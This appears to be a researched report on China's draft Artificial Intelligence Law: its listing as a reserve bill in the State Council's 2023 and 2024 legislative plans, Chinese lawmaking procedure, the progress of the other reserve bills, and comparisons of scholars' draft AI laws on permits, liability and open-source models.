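# The draft Artificial Intelligence Law in China's State Council legislative work plans of 2023 and 2024

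## How China plans its laws, and which AI rules it had by mid-2023

The Artificial Intelligence Law is a proposed national statute on AI in China. The State Council, the country's cabinet, included a draft of it in its annual legislative plans in June 2023 and May 2024. Both plans listed the bill as being prepared for submission to the legislature but gave no submission date, and no official draft had appeared by November 2026. How binding such a listing is depends on the role these plans play in moving a Chinese bill from a ministry to a vote.

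### Laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules

The National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, ranks the country's legal instruments in its *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). Laws rank directly below the constitution, and only the NPC and its Standing Committee can pass them. The full NPC has nearly 3,000 delegates and meets once a year for about ten days. The Standing Committee has around 170 members, meets roughly every two months and passes the great majority of laws, according to the *FAQs* on NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature. Only the full NPC can pass the "basic laws" on crime, civil matters and state institutions.

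Administrative regulations rank below laws. The State Council issues them with the premier's signature, to carry out a law or to exercise its administrative powers under the constitution. Departmental rules rank below both. A ministry or agency adopts them at its own meeting, and its head signs them.

Ministries may issue departmental rules only to implement a law or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. Without a basis in one of those, the rules may not reduce the rights of citizens or companies, add to their obligations or expand the ministry's own powers. When a matter falls under more than one ministry, the ministries must issue rules jointly or ask the State Council for an administrative regulation. Rules from different ministries carry equal weight, and if they conflict, the State Council decides which provisions apply.

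Article 11 of the Legislation Law lists the subjects that require a law, including crimes and their punishment, penalties that restrict personal freedom, the basic tax system, the expropriation of private property, the basic civil system and the system of litigation. The legislature can authorise the State Council to regulate part of such a subject provisionally, normally for five years at most, but not crimes, penalties that restrict personal freedom or the judicial system. AI as such is not on the list, so China's ministries could regulate it without waiting for an AI law, as long as they could cite a higher instrument as their basis.

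### From a ministry's draft to a vote

The legislature's own committees draft some laws, but a bill in the State Council's plan normally begins in a ministry. Drafters may consult outside experts or commission them to write a text. Until the State Council sends the bill to the legislature, it follows the same steps as a State Council regulation, as Article 34 of the council's 2017 regulations on how to make regulations (*行政法规制定程序条例*) provides.

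The drafting ministry consults the bodies and people concerned and normally publishes the draft for at least 30 days of comment, unless the State Council decides against publication. It must negotiate with every other ministry whose duties the draft affects. If the draft would divide up responsibilities, create permits or cost money, the ministry also needs the consent of the authorities for staffing, finance or tax. The minister then signs the draft and submits it to the State Council, with an explanation of who disagreed about the main points and how the drafters dealt with the disagreements.

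The Ministry of Justice, which now does the work of the State Council's legal office, reviews submitted drafts. It circulates each draft again to ministries, local governments and experts, and tries to broker agreement. It can put a draft on hold or return it if, for instance, the basic conditions for legislating are not yet in place or ministries are still in dispute over its main provisions. Disputes that the ministry cannot settle go to the State Council's leaders. The draft then goes to the State Council's executive meeting for approval. The regulations set no deadline for these steps, and drafting can take years.

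Once the State Council has submitted the bill, the Council of Chairpersons takes over. This is the inner leadership of the Standing Committee: its chairman, vice-chairpersons and secretary-general. They decide when the bill goes on the agenda, and they may advise the State Council to rework it first. The normal course is then three readings, each at a separate session:

1. At the first reading the sponsor explains the bill and members discuss it in small groups. The Standing Committee then publishes the draft for at least 30 days of comment, unless the Council of Chairpersons decides otherwise.
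2. At the second reading the Constitution and Law Committee, the one committee that revises every bill on the agenda, reports on its changes and on the main issues.
3. At the third reading the same committee reports on the outcome of its review. A vote usually follows, and the bill needs a majority of all members of the Standing Committee, including the absent ones.

The president then promulgates the law, which is a formality. A bill with broad agreement may pass after two readings, and a narrow or urgent one after one. Contentious bills take longer. Wan (2026), in *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation*, mentions a property law that went through seven readings in the Standing Committee and a securities law that needed five. If deep disagreement stalls a bill for two years, the Council of Chairpersons may end consideration of it.

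Bills rarely fail in the Standing Committee. NPC Observer found only one bill in the Standing Committee's history that failed to win a majority, and four others that it shelved indefinitely, the latest in 2017. The 51 bills that went through three readings between 2018 and 2023 took an average of about ten months from first reading to passage. The Communist Party's leadership settles the major questions, and the Standing Committee is unlikely to depart from its decisions. So a bill that reaches the Standing Committee will very probably become law, and fairly soon. Its prospects are less certain earlier, while it is with the ministries and the Ministry of Justice, and outsiders see little of that stage.

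### What a place in a plan is worth

The legislature works from a five-year plan and an annual plan, and the State Council has an annual plan of its own.

Each Standing Committee since 1993 has adopted a five-year legislative plan. The Council of Chairpersons passes it, and the Party's central leadership has to approve it. The plan for 2023 to 2028 came out on 7 September 2023, three months after the State Council first listed an AI Law. It has 79 projects in Category I, which are considered ready enough to submit within the term, and 51 in Category II, to be submitted when conditions allow. Category III lists about a dozen subjects that need more study.

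Descriptions of how binding the five-year plans are differ slightly. In the notes to its translation, NPC Observer (2023) called them guidelines without binding force. In a longer analysis, it placed them "somewhere between binding authorities and mere recommendations", nearer to the binding end. It supported this with figures showing that the previous two legislatures took up about 75% of their Category I projects and about 25% of those in Category II. Zhao Leji, the Standing Committee's chairman, described the plan as a basis for the term's work that the legislature could adjust as needs changed.

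The plan mentions AI only in a paragraph at the end of Category I, which leaves room for unlisted bills in several broad fields, including the "healthy development of artificial intelligence". It does not name an AI law. NPC Observer read this to mean that AI legislation had the same priority as a Category I project, but that the legislature might not consider such a law.

The NPC Standing Committee's annual plan needs only the approval of the Council of Chairpersons, usually given in two steps. The Council approved the 2023 plan provisionally in December 2022 and settled it on 14 April 2023. The committee's 2026 plan, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), was likewise approved in principle in December 2025 and changed in April 2026. NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) counted 35 projects for review in 2023 and 25 "backup projects", bills that would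 most likely pass eventually but were unlikely to come up that year. An AI law was in neither group. Backup projects can move up, as a revision of the Counterespionage Law had just done.

The State Council's annual plan matters most here. The Ministry of Justice draws it up and must coordinate it with the legislature's plans. The State Council approves the plan under the Legislation Law, and the State Council's procedure regulations also require approval by the Party's Central Committee before publication. The plan works as an instruction to the ministries, which must proceed with their drafts while the Ministry of Justice follows their progress. The State Council may adjust the plan during the year, but it cannot oblige the Standing Committee to take up a bill. A revision of the procedure regulations, which took effect on 1 July 2026, after both AI listings, requires drafting departments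 to carry out the plan rigorously, as a Ministry of Justice official explained to Zhang (2026) of the *People's Daily*.

The State Council's list of projects for 2023, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), divides its bills for the legislature into two groups. The first is a numbered list of 17 scheduled bills under the words 拟提请审议 ("planned for submission for deliberation"), each with the ministry or agency drafting it. The AI Law is in the second group, 34 reserve bills listed in a single sentence that begins with 预备提请 ("preparing to submit") and gives no drafters or dates.

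The Chinese word for "preparing" also appeared in the State Council's plan for 2016, which had four tiers, according to China Development Brief's *The General Office of the State Council issues the 2016 Legislative Work* (2016): urgent projects, projects to finish within the year, preparatory projects (预备项目) and research projects. If the word has kept its sense, a reserve bill is more than a subject for study, but some reserve bills are much further along than others. The Ministry of Transport's *交通运输部2023年立法计划* (2023) shows that revisions of the Railway Law and the Civil Aviation Law, both reserve bills that year, were already under review at the Ministry of Justice. The State Council's list did not show how far work on each bill had progressed.

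The five-year plan, published in September 2023, marked four of the seventeen scheduled bills as submitted (those on food security, preschool education, academic degrees and public-order penalties) and none of the 34 reserve bills. It included almost all of the reserve bills, some under a slightly different name or as a companion to another bill. The AI Law is the only one of the 34 with no title of its own in the plan.

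### The AI rules of 2021 to 2023

China already regulated AI by then, through departmental rules. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Sheehan (2023) singled out three sets. He calls them "regulations", as most writers in English do, but the State Council did not issue them. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, was the lead author of all three. In December 2021 it and three other bodies issued rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what users see in a news or video feed. These rules restrict price discrimination, protect workers whose shifts an algorithm sets, and give users the right to switch recommendations off. They also created a registry in which developers must file details of any algorithm that could sway public opinion, along with a security self-assessment. In November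 2022, five days before the release of ChatGPT, came rules on "deep synthesis", meaning synthetic text, images, audio and video. They require labels on synthetic content that might mislead the public. In April 2023 the regulator published draft rules on generative AI that would have required providers to ensure that both training data and output were "true and accurate". No provider of a large language model could have guaranteed that, and the final version, issued in July 2023, was much less restrictive.

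Each set of rules covers a family of applications, and the regulator filled gaps by writing another. The deep synthesis rules covered only services provided over the internet, and the generative AI draft was partly an attempt to bring in the rest. Sheehan contrasts this "vertical" method with a "horizontal" law such as the European Union's AI Act, which covers the technology across its uses. A national law could have given China one set of definitions and duties for AI in factories, banks and cars as well as online, and settled which ministry was in charge of what. But an administrative regulation might have been enough for much of that, since the State Council outranks its ministries and can divide the work among them. Only a law could create new crimes, set detention as a penalty or change the basic civil system, which would probably include the main principles of liability for harm.

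## June 2023: the wording of the first entry and how it was read

The State Council (2023) released its legislative plan for the year on 6 June. Accounts that put it in May may be using the date officials signed the circular, which is normally shortly before publication, or may be confusing it with the legislature's own plan, which came out on 29 May. The State Council's English notice of the release mentions the 17 scheduled bills and names three of their subjects: food security, infectious diseases and cultural relics. It does not mention AI, which appears only in the plan's list of bills, well down the page.

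### The entry

The State Council's sentence listing reserve bills opens with 预备提请全国人大常委会审议, roughly "preparing to submit to the NPC Standing Committee for deliberation", and continues with 34 titles. The 25th, between a law on radio and television and one on pharmacists, is 人工智能法草案, "draft Artificial Intelligence Law". Digital Policy Alert's *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of digital regulation, translates this as "preparing a draft Artificial Intelligence Law for submission". The translation is fair, but it could suggest that someone was already writing the bill, whereas the Chinese refers to preparing to submit it. The word for "draft" (草案) doesn't show whether writing had begun, because it ends all 34 titles.

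The draft AI law's position in the sentence probably means little, because the titles seem to be ordered by subject rather than urgency. Accounting is listed next to certified public accountants, and commercial banks next to banking supervision.

The lack of a named drafter matters more, because it leaves outsiders with no ministry to hold responsible for the bill. The choice of ministry was not obvious. Sheehan considered the Cyberspace Administration the clear leader in AI regulation, but thought its position might weaken as the rules moved beyond online content, its main expertise. He expected the Ministry of Science and Technology to gain from a recent government restructuring and from growing interest in regulating AI research. The State Council may have chosen a drafter privately without publishing its decision.

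The entry showed that the State Council planned, at least provisionally, to cover AI as a whole in a law rather than in an administrative regulation. The same plan lists 17 administrative regulations for that year and 19 more in preparation, among them rules on network data security, drone flights and the sharing of government data, but none about AI as a whole.

The entry gives only the law's title, which is unusually bare. The names of Chinese laws often indicate their purpose, as with the Hazardous Chemicals *Safety* Law on the reserve list and the Digital Economy *Promotion* Law in the legislature's five-year plan. "Artificial Intelligence Law" could be the title of a statute that subsidises the industry, licenses it, or mainly divides responsibilities among ministries. The State Council had committed itself to preparing a bill, but not to submitting one in 2023.

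### What reporters and analysts made of it

The boldest reading appeared two days after the release, in *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times. The article said the State Council would submit a draft to the Standing Committee in 2023. It quoted Li Zonghui, a specialist in AI law at a university in Nanjing, who traced the idea to the State Council's 2017 AI development plan, which had called for an initial system of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms.

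Feng (2023), in *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, an article for the *South China Morning Post*, also expected a draft to be ready for the legislature within the year. The article lists the AI Law among "more than 50 measures" that the Standing Committee was to review, which suggests how this reading arose. The plan has 17 scheduled bills and 34 reserve bills, 51 in total, so Feng almost certainly added the two groups together and applied the wording for the scheduled bills to both.

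The text does not support either report, since the AI Law was only a reserve bill. The timetable was also implausible, because submitting a bill by December would have meant going from a first draft to the State Council's approval in under seven months. *Global Times* gave the State Council as its source for the date, and no AI bill reached the Standing Committee that year, so the Party newspaper is unlikely to have known something that was not in the plan.

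Two other outlets were more careful. TechNode (2023), a technology news site, wrote that the State Council would submit the draft but had set no specific timeline. It was right about the timeline but slightly overstated how certain the submission was. *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023), in the business magazine Caixin, came closest to the Chinese wording, reporting that the State Council was "preparing" a draft for review and that the timeline was unclear. Both outlets tied the law to generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, although nothing in the entry limits the law to it. The association was natural in the summer of 2023, when the internet regulator's draft rules on chatbots were two months old.

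In a forecast published on 10 July, Sheehan wrote that China would probably issue a comprehensive AI law "in the years ahead". He based this less on the plan than on the way the earlier rules had built on one another. His main example was the algorithm registry, since the rules on deep synthesis and the draft rules on generative AI also required filings to it. Each round of rules gave officials a tool they could reuse and more practice in using it, which Sheehan compared to scaffolding. A national law could adopt the registry and the security self-assessment as the "capstone" on the narrower rules.

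Sheehan's forecast of "the years ahead" has held up better than the timing in the press reports, though a forecast that vague is hard to get wrong. His view that tools such as the registry will help lead to a national law is more doubtful. If the registry makes each new set of narrow rules easier to write, it also weakens the case for a broad law, because the regulator can cover the next application quickly without one. The absence of an official draft by November 2026 is equally consistent with slow progress towards a national law and with a government that was managing without one.

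### AI in the legislature's own plans

Readers in June 2023 could have checked the press reports against the Standing Committee's plan for the year, published eight days before the State Council's. The committee's plan listed no AI law, even among its backup projects. NPC Observer's list of those projects has ten new laws, and seven of them also appear in the State Council's sentence on reserve bills, including those on telecommunications, pharmacists and healthcare security. The omission of an AI law is not conclusive, because the committee's plan dates from mid-April and a project that took shape in the spring could have come too late for it. The plan also left room for urgent bills it did not list, in fields that included the governance of cybersecurity.

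The five-year plan of September 2023 moved AI to Category I from the lowest category, where it had been in the 2018 to 2023 plan. NPC Observer (2023) counted five subjects that moved up from the lowest category. Four were listed as bills with titles: a law on territorial planning in Category I, and laws on industry associations, social credit and the rights of overseas Chinese in Category II. AI was listed without a title, in the closing paragraph of Category I. One plausible reason is that nobody had yet agreed on what sort of law it should be.

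That paragraph can lead to legislation. The previous plan had a similar one, and the legislature then passed a fair number of bills in two of the fields it covered, defence and national security. But the new plan's wording, in NPC Observer's translation, provides for making, changing, repealing or interpreting laws, or for passing decisions, where the Party leadership's policies require it. A few AI clauses in existing laws would satisfy that wording without a new statute.

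### What became of the 34 reserve bills

The progress of the other bills in the sentence gives some idea of how much being listed there meant for a bill's prospects. The table shows where the 34 bills stood after the Standing Committee's session of early November 2026, more than three years later.

| Position | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 14 | 2024: accounting, statistics. 2025: unfair competition, national parks, urban residents' committees, foreign trade, civil aviation, fisheries, hazardous chemicals. 2026: national development plans, certified public accountants, healthcare security, farmland protection, lawyers |
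| Before the Standing Committee | 3 | Prisons, banking supervision, road traffic safety |
| On the legislature's 2026 plan | 4 | Central bank, tax collection, teachers, fire and rescue personnel |
| None of these | 13 | **Artificial intelligence**, consumption tax, railways, telecommunications, metrology, commercial banks, insurance, police, customs, government offices, radio and television, pharmacists, animal and plant quarantine |

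Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the most recent laws. Its *China's top legislature concludes standing committee session* (2026) covers the June amendment on accountants, and its *China passes healthcare security law, appoints civil affairs minister* (2026) covers three more reserve bills, on healthcare security, farmland and lawyers, all passed on 28 August. The Standing Committee instead sent the bill on development plans to the full NPC in December 2025 (CCTV+, 2025), and the NPC passed it the following spring. Changhao's *Year in Review* (2025), written for NPC Observer, mentions the 2025 laws on national parks and neighbourhood committees, among others.

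Among the bills still before the Standing Committee, the prison administration bill was on the agenda in April 2026 (NPC Observer, *NPCSC Session Watch*, 2026), and the banking supervision and road traffic bills were under review in August (Xinhua, *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). The four bills in the third row come from a preview of the legislature's 2026 plan (Changhao, *2025 Recording & Review Report*, 2026), and some may have reached the Standing Committee since. Bills in the last row may have moved too, since the lawyers bill passed four months after the preview without being named in it. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), which covers the session that closed on 6 November, adds no reserve bill to the total. The only AI item it reports is the ratification of an agreement to establish a World Artificial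 Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

At least 17 of the 34 reserve bills, or half, had reached the legislature in about three years and five months, and 14 had passed. The first to pass, on accounting, did so in June 2024. Of the 17 scheduled bills, 16 had become law by the end of 2025, and the last, on social assistance, was on the 2026 plan. The difference between scheduled and reserve bills, which the early press reports missed, was therefore large in practice.

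Some of the 14 passed in a reduced form or by another route. The State Council had planned full revisions of the laws on lawyers and on certified public accountants, but the legislature passed decisions amending them, a lighter procedure. The lawyers amendment dealt with legal services involving foreign countries, among other things. In September 2023, the five-year plan assigned the revision of the law on urban residents' committees to a committee of the NPC instead of the State Council.

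The figures do not necessarily mean that the AI Law had even odds of passing, although it resembles the other bills in some respects. It would be a new law, but new laws passed about as often as revisions and amendments. Five of the 12 new laws on the list passed, and nine of the 22 revisions and amendments, or about 41% in each case. A bill's rank in the five-year plan also made little difference. Ten of the 24 reserve bills in Category I passed, and four of the nine in Category II.

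But by September 2023 the government had already published drafts of at least seven of the other bills for comment, according to NPC Observer. Even those seven moved slowly. Two of them, on national parks and residents' committees, passed in 2025, and the road traffic bill reached the Standing Committee in 2026. The central bank and teachers bills were on that year's plan, while those on metrology and commercial banks were not in the preview. No official draft of the AI Law was public by November 2026, so it had still not visibly reached the stage these seven were at in 2023. It was therefore probably less likely to pass soon than the average bill on the list.

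Competition for the legislature's time may be part of the explanation. In 2025 the Standing Committee deliberated 40 drafts and adopted 24, of which only six were new laws, according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026). An AI bill would compete for one of those few places, and other bills can cover parts of its subject. The road traffic revision, one of the 34, has a separate chapter on autonomous vehicles. If it passes, China will have national statutory rules for one important use of AI, with or without a general AI law.

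The count cannot show how quickly the AI Law would pass if the Party leadership decided it was urgent. The Private Economy Promotion Law was not among the State Council's 51 bills of 2023 or the 130 projects in the five-year plan, but the Standing Committee passed it on 30 April 2025, after three readings in quick succession and without the usual public consultation on the second draft.

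## The scholars' draft laws, August 2023 to October 2026

The 2023 entry listed the AI Law by title only, so academics who wanted to debate the law wrote their own drafts. The main ones came from a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, from a group of legal scholars at several universities, and from Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. All are unofficial, and Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, calls such texts academic proposals.

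### Why academics write whole laws

Scholars who publish early may have a better chance of influencing whichever ministry drafts the bill. The CASS team offered its text as a reference for legislative work, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a set of comments on the draft from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Writing a full statute also makes scholars decide questions that an essay can leave open, such as who issues a licence and within how many days.

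Some of the scholars also had a foreign audience in mind. Zhang Linghan, a leading author of the universities' draft and one of two Chinese experts on a United Nations advisory body on AI, told the Global Times that the draft showed China's approach to AI governance to an international audience. The University of Hong Kong's event notice *Will the EU's AI Act Have a 'Brussels Effect' on China?* (2024) describes the scholars as "actively seeking feedback".

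The influence of such drafts is hard to judge. Graham Webster, who introduced the DigiChina forum, wrote that they sometimes feed directly into an official bill, but that in other cases the whole project falters. His example is the Personal Information Protection Law. A government office asked a team of scholars to work on the subject, and they produced a draft in 2005. The project then stalled until officials resumed it in the late 2010s. By then, technology and the surrounding law had changed so much that the draft was no longer usable, and little of it is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

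That is a discouraging precedent, especially as the 2005 team was working at the government's request. But it is a single case, and the long delay explains much of the outcome. An AI bill that moved sooner might borrow more. The drafters may also influence the law as advisers, even if their texts are not used. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that government advisers on AI legislation helped write the second version of the CASS draft.

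### The Model Law

The CASS team, under the legal scholar Zhou Hui, released version 1.0 of its Model Law on 16 August 2023, about ten weeks after the State Council's plan. The date comes from Beijing Normal University's *China Released the First "Demonstration Artificial Intelligence Law 1.0"*. A minor update, version 1.1, followed on 7 September, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023). Version 2.0 came out on 16 April 2024 and version 3.0 on 28 June 2025. The article numbers below come from version 1.0 in DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), which the AI safety organisation Concordia AI arranged.

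The main instrument is a "negative list" of AI products and services. Anyone developing or providing something on the list would first need a permit (Articles 23 and 24). A national AI authority would write the list and update it periodically, considering how important the AI was to the economy and society and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, altered or misused it. The draft gives no examples of what might be on the list, but the authority would have to publish it at least six months before the law took effect (Article 73).

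Applicants for a permit must be legal entities established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. They also need specialist staff for safety and human supervision, an ethics review system and an emergency plan (Article 25). The authority has 45 days to decide and can extend that by ten days (Article 27). After a major security incident it may suspend the permit, and it may revoke the permit if the company does not fix the problems in time (Article 28).

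A provider of AI that is not on the list would only have to file some details within ten working days of launch, including the type of algorithm and a safety self-assessment (Article 44). This resembles the existing algorithm registry but would cover AI of every kind.

The authority would be a new National AI Office (Article 12), with powers to license, make rules and investigate. This may be the hardest part of the draft to enact, because the ministries that already regulate AI would have to give up some of their powers.

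Providers have most of the duties. They must tell users that they are dealing with AI (Article 35), explain decisions that greatly affect individuals (Article 36) and carry out an audit at least every two years (Article 46). Developers must prevent harmful bias in training data and design (Article 37) and help providers comply. Article 43 also requires developers of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products, to manage security risks, cut off customers who seriously break the law and set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders.

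A company that develops or provides listed AI without a permit could face a fine of up to 4% of its previous year's revenue (Article 63). The maximum fine for other serious violations is 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of revenue (Article 61). In civil cases, a company that has neglected its duties under the law must pay for the harm its AI causes unless it can prove it was not at fault (Article 66).

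Some of the cross-references are wrong. Article 63 sets penalties for violating Article 32, which lets people ask the authority questions; the intended reference must be Article 24. The general fines cover violations of Articles 34 to 51, which leaves out the duty in Article 33 to test AI before launch but includes Article 51, which lists the authority's own tasks.

### The draft of March 2024

On 16 March 2024 Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) published *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a rival draft of 96 articles. Like the Model Law, it is unofficial. Six of its seven drafters work at universities, and the seventh, Cheng Ying, works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry.

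Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call the Model Law centralised and precautionary, and the March draft flexible and tiered. All five are also listed as creators of version 3.0 of the Model Law, so this is not a hostile description. The description fits the texts fairly well. The March draft creates no new regulator and no general licence. Existing departments supervise AI in their own fields, and a national mechanism coordinates them (Articles 58 and 59). Companies need a licence only where another law or administrative regulation requires one (Article 49).

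The draft replaces the negative list with a category of "critical AI" (Article 50). This covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, size and use. The draft does not set that level. Companies with critical AI must appoint a person responsible for its protection, assess its risks every year and prepare for emergencies (Articles 52 to 56).

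The draft devotes 18 articles to supporting the industry, compared with eight in the Model Law. These provide for shared computing power for small and medium-sized firms (Article 16), pools of public data (Article 21) and tax credits (Article 29). Article 24 would let developers train on copyrighted data without permission or payment if the use differs from the data's original purpose, does not affect the data's normal use and does not unreasonably harm the owner. Developers would also have to mark the source conspicuously, but the article does not explain how to do that for a model trained on millions of works.

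Article 85 of the draft makes a provider of ordinary AI liable if it has failed to meet its duties under the law, and a provider of critical AI liable unless it can prove that it was not at fault. AI's decisions may serve only as a reference in state bodies, courts and medicine (Articles 69, 70 and 72).

The law would apply to activities abroad that may affect China's security or the rights of people in China (Article 2). It would not apply to personal use, scientific research or "free and open-source AI" (Article 95).

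### One company under both drafts

Suppose a Chinese company trains a large general-purpose model, offers it to the public through a paid app, and lets anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The table shows the company's main obligations, with article numbers in brackets. The Model Law has two columns because nobody knows whether such a model would be on the negative list.

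| Stage | Model Law 1.0, if listed | Model Law 1.0, if not listed | March 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Permit (24) | No permit or filing | No permit, unless another law requires one (49) |
| Before launch | Permit must also cover public release (24); security testing (33) | Security testing (33) | Risk assessment, which the company may do itself (42) |
| After launch | New permit if changes alter the risks (29) | Filing within ten working days (44) | If officials classify the model as critical: registration within seven working days of the notice (53), then yearly assessments (54) |
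| Because the model is general-purpose | Outside supervisory body and yearly social responsibility report (43) | The same | Value alignment, with regular safety assessments reported to the regulator (77) |
| Release of weights | No exemption | No exemption | Outside the law if free and open-source (95) |

The drafts differ most in when a company can start training a model. If the model is on the negative list, the company cannot begin until the authority agrees. Its application must include a safety assessment and summaries of technical logs (Article 26), although the model does not exist yet. The drafters may have been thinking of products that were already running. Under the March draft, training can start at once, and officials might classify the model as critical only after it is widely used, since the scale of its use is one of the criteria.

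Another difficulty is that the Chinese text of the Model Law defines a developer as someone who *only* does research and development (Article 71). Taken literally, this would exempt our company from the foundation-model duties in Article 43, because the company also sells access to its model. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, since most leading AI companies both develop models and sell access to them.

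The drafts differ most on the release of the weights. The Model Law counts anyone who offers AI to the public as a provider, even if they charge nothing, and its definition of AI includes models. So the company would have the same duties for the download as for the app, but it could not fulfil some of them, such as cutting off a customer who already has the weights or withdrawing a faulty model from other people's computers.

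Under the March draft, the company would have to assess the app's risks but could probably publish the same model's weights without an assessment. If another business then used the weights illegally and harmed someone, the company would not share liability, even if it knew what was happening (Article 90). This is generous, since a company can correct its app but cannot recall the weights. The exemption is also unclear, because the draft does not define "open-source" and weights released without the training code or data might not qualify.

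### What critics disputed and what changed

The DigiChina forum appeared on 23 August 2023, so its five contributors discussed only version 1.0. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI and Mingli Shi both thought the negative list's success would depend on its contents. Shi warned that a long or vague list might still hold back the technology. Johanna Costigan, a writer, described the listed items as "off-limits", which is too strong because a company with a permit could develop them. Hunter Dorwart, of the law firm Bird & Bird, pointed out that the draft bans no applications outright.

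Zhou and Costigan also interpreted the draft's approach to risk differently. Zhou saw the articles on foundation models and human control as a sign that Chinese experts shared some of the international concern about advanced AI. Costigan welcomed the draft as a practical alternative to Western open letters about catastrophe, which she thought distracted from present harms. The text partly supports Zhou. Article 4 calls for humans to remain able to supervise and control AI, and Article 50 requires providers of listed AI to make sure people can step in at any time. But most of the draft covers more ordinary matters such as discrimination, data security and consumer rights, and it names no specific catastrophic risk.

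Shi doubted that the National AI Office would stop several agencies from claiming authority over the same thing, a problem Chinese critics call "nine dragons governing water". The Personal Information Protection Law had put the internet regulator in charge of coordination, yet supervision of privacy remained fragmented. She thought the new office would need explicit powers, and the law would have to limit those of existing agencies. Qiheng Chen added that lawmakers should first identify the harms from AI that existing law could not handle. The March draft avoids the dispute over a new office by leaving existing departments in charge, but their authority could still overlap.

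Chen liked that the draft separated developers from providers, which the 2023 rules on generative AI had treated as one group. He objected that it made no allowance for open-source models, whose authors might lack the money to comply. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reported that version 2.0 had more detail on open-source AI and intellectual property, but not whether Chen's comment influenced the change. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) kept the negative list, according to the drafters' summary.

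*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, keeps the list but does more for companies. It adds a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI, tax incentives for small firms and rewards for open-source work. It also includes protection for whistleblowers. The Model Law has therefore moved some way towards the March draft's concern for industry, while keeping its licences.

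In 2024 members of both teams, including Zhou Hui and most of the March drafters, contributed to Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a journal symposium on whether an AI law was necessary and feasible. The journal's editors wrote that most scholars now wanted faster legislation, but that its aims, structure and specific rules were still in dispute.

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes that gives courts guidance on two of the contested points, leaving less for an AI law to settle. In CCTV News's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"* (2026), the legal scholar Shen Weixing explained that the opinion bases liability on fault and relieves open-source developers of responsibility, partly because they cannot control what others do with their work. The March draft takes a similar position on open source, but the similarity does not show that the judges took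 the idea from the draft.

### The Zhejiang University draft

Zhejiang University launched its draft, which remains an academic proposal, on 24 September 2026, and press coverage continued into October. Red Star News (2026) reports in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* that the team worked for almost half a year and cut the text from 174 articles to 99. The team visited more than 20 companies and spoke with ministries, while also researching two local regulations for Hangzhou.

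The draft rests on a theory of "fit". Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's institute for digital law, told Red Star News that AI becomes risky when a system's powers, its reliability and its task do not match, rather than simply because it is powerful. The draft grades all three:

- **Ability** (能) is what the system can do by itself, in four levels from assisting a person to acting autonomously.
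- **Cognitive maturity** (智) is how reliable it is for its intended use, also in four levels. The criteria include accuracy, recognition of unusual inputs and whether the system's confidence matches its results.
- **Task** (事) is what people ask it to do, at low, general or high impact. Tasks that affect health, liberty, employment or the courts, among others, count as high-impact by default.

For example, an AI system that reads medical images quickly may suit routine scans but not rare and difficult diseases. Sun would move a weak system to simpler work rather than scrap it. Sun would also ban some applications regardless of the grades, which goes further than version 1.0 of the Model Law.

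*中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, argues for this approach. It says that "risk anxiety" leads people to treat AI as a single thing, and that a law built around a list of risks may not reflect what systems can do. The criticism is somewhat persuasive against a negative list that sorts products by name. But the draft requires an assessment for each version, use and setting. A general-purpose model like the one in the example has no fixed task, so it would need many assessments, and it is not obvious who would do them once the weights were public.

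Companies had complained of duplicate compliance, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said that the draft offers solutions to all three problems while protecting users' rights. Dorwart had likewise warned of duplication in 2023, saying that filings and security assessments under an AI law could overlap with those under data law. Sun's scheme could help because the same grades would guide supervision, market access and liability, and a small firm with a low-impact product should face lighter duties. It would help less if regulators added its assessments to their existing ones, or if frequent software updates meant frequent reassessment.

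Sun acknowledges that the draft needs more detail on how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how the assessments would fit with existing liability rules. Vagueness on the first two points would hurt small firms most, because they are least able to pay for repeated tests or a dispute over a grade. The team has called the text version 1.0 and plans to revise it.

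## May 2024 to December 2026: from a second listing to "comprehensive legislation"

The State Council's plan for 2024, published on 9 May, listed the AI Law again. In the English version given by Wininger (2024) in *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan*, the draft Artificial Intelligence Law and a revision of the Trademark Law "are prepared to be submitted" to the NPC Standing Committee for review. This wording marks reserve bills, as it did in 2023. The State Council had lengthened its list of scheduled bills from 17 to 21, the number given in its English notice, *China to step up legislation for 2024* (2024), but after a year of preparation the AI Law was still not among them.

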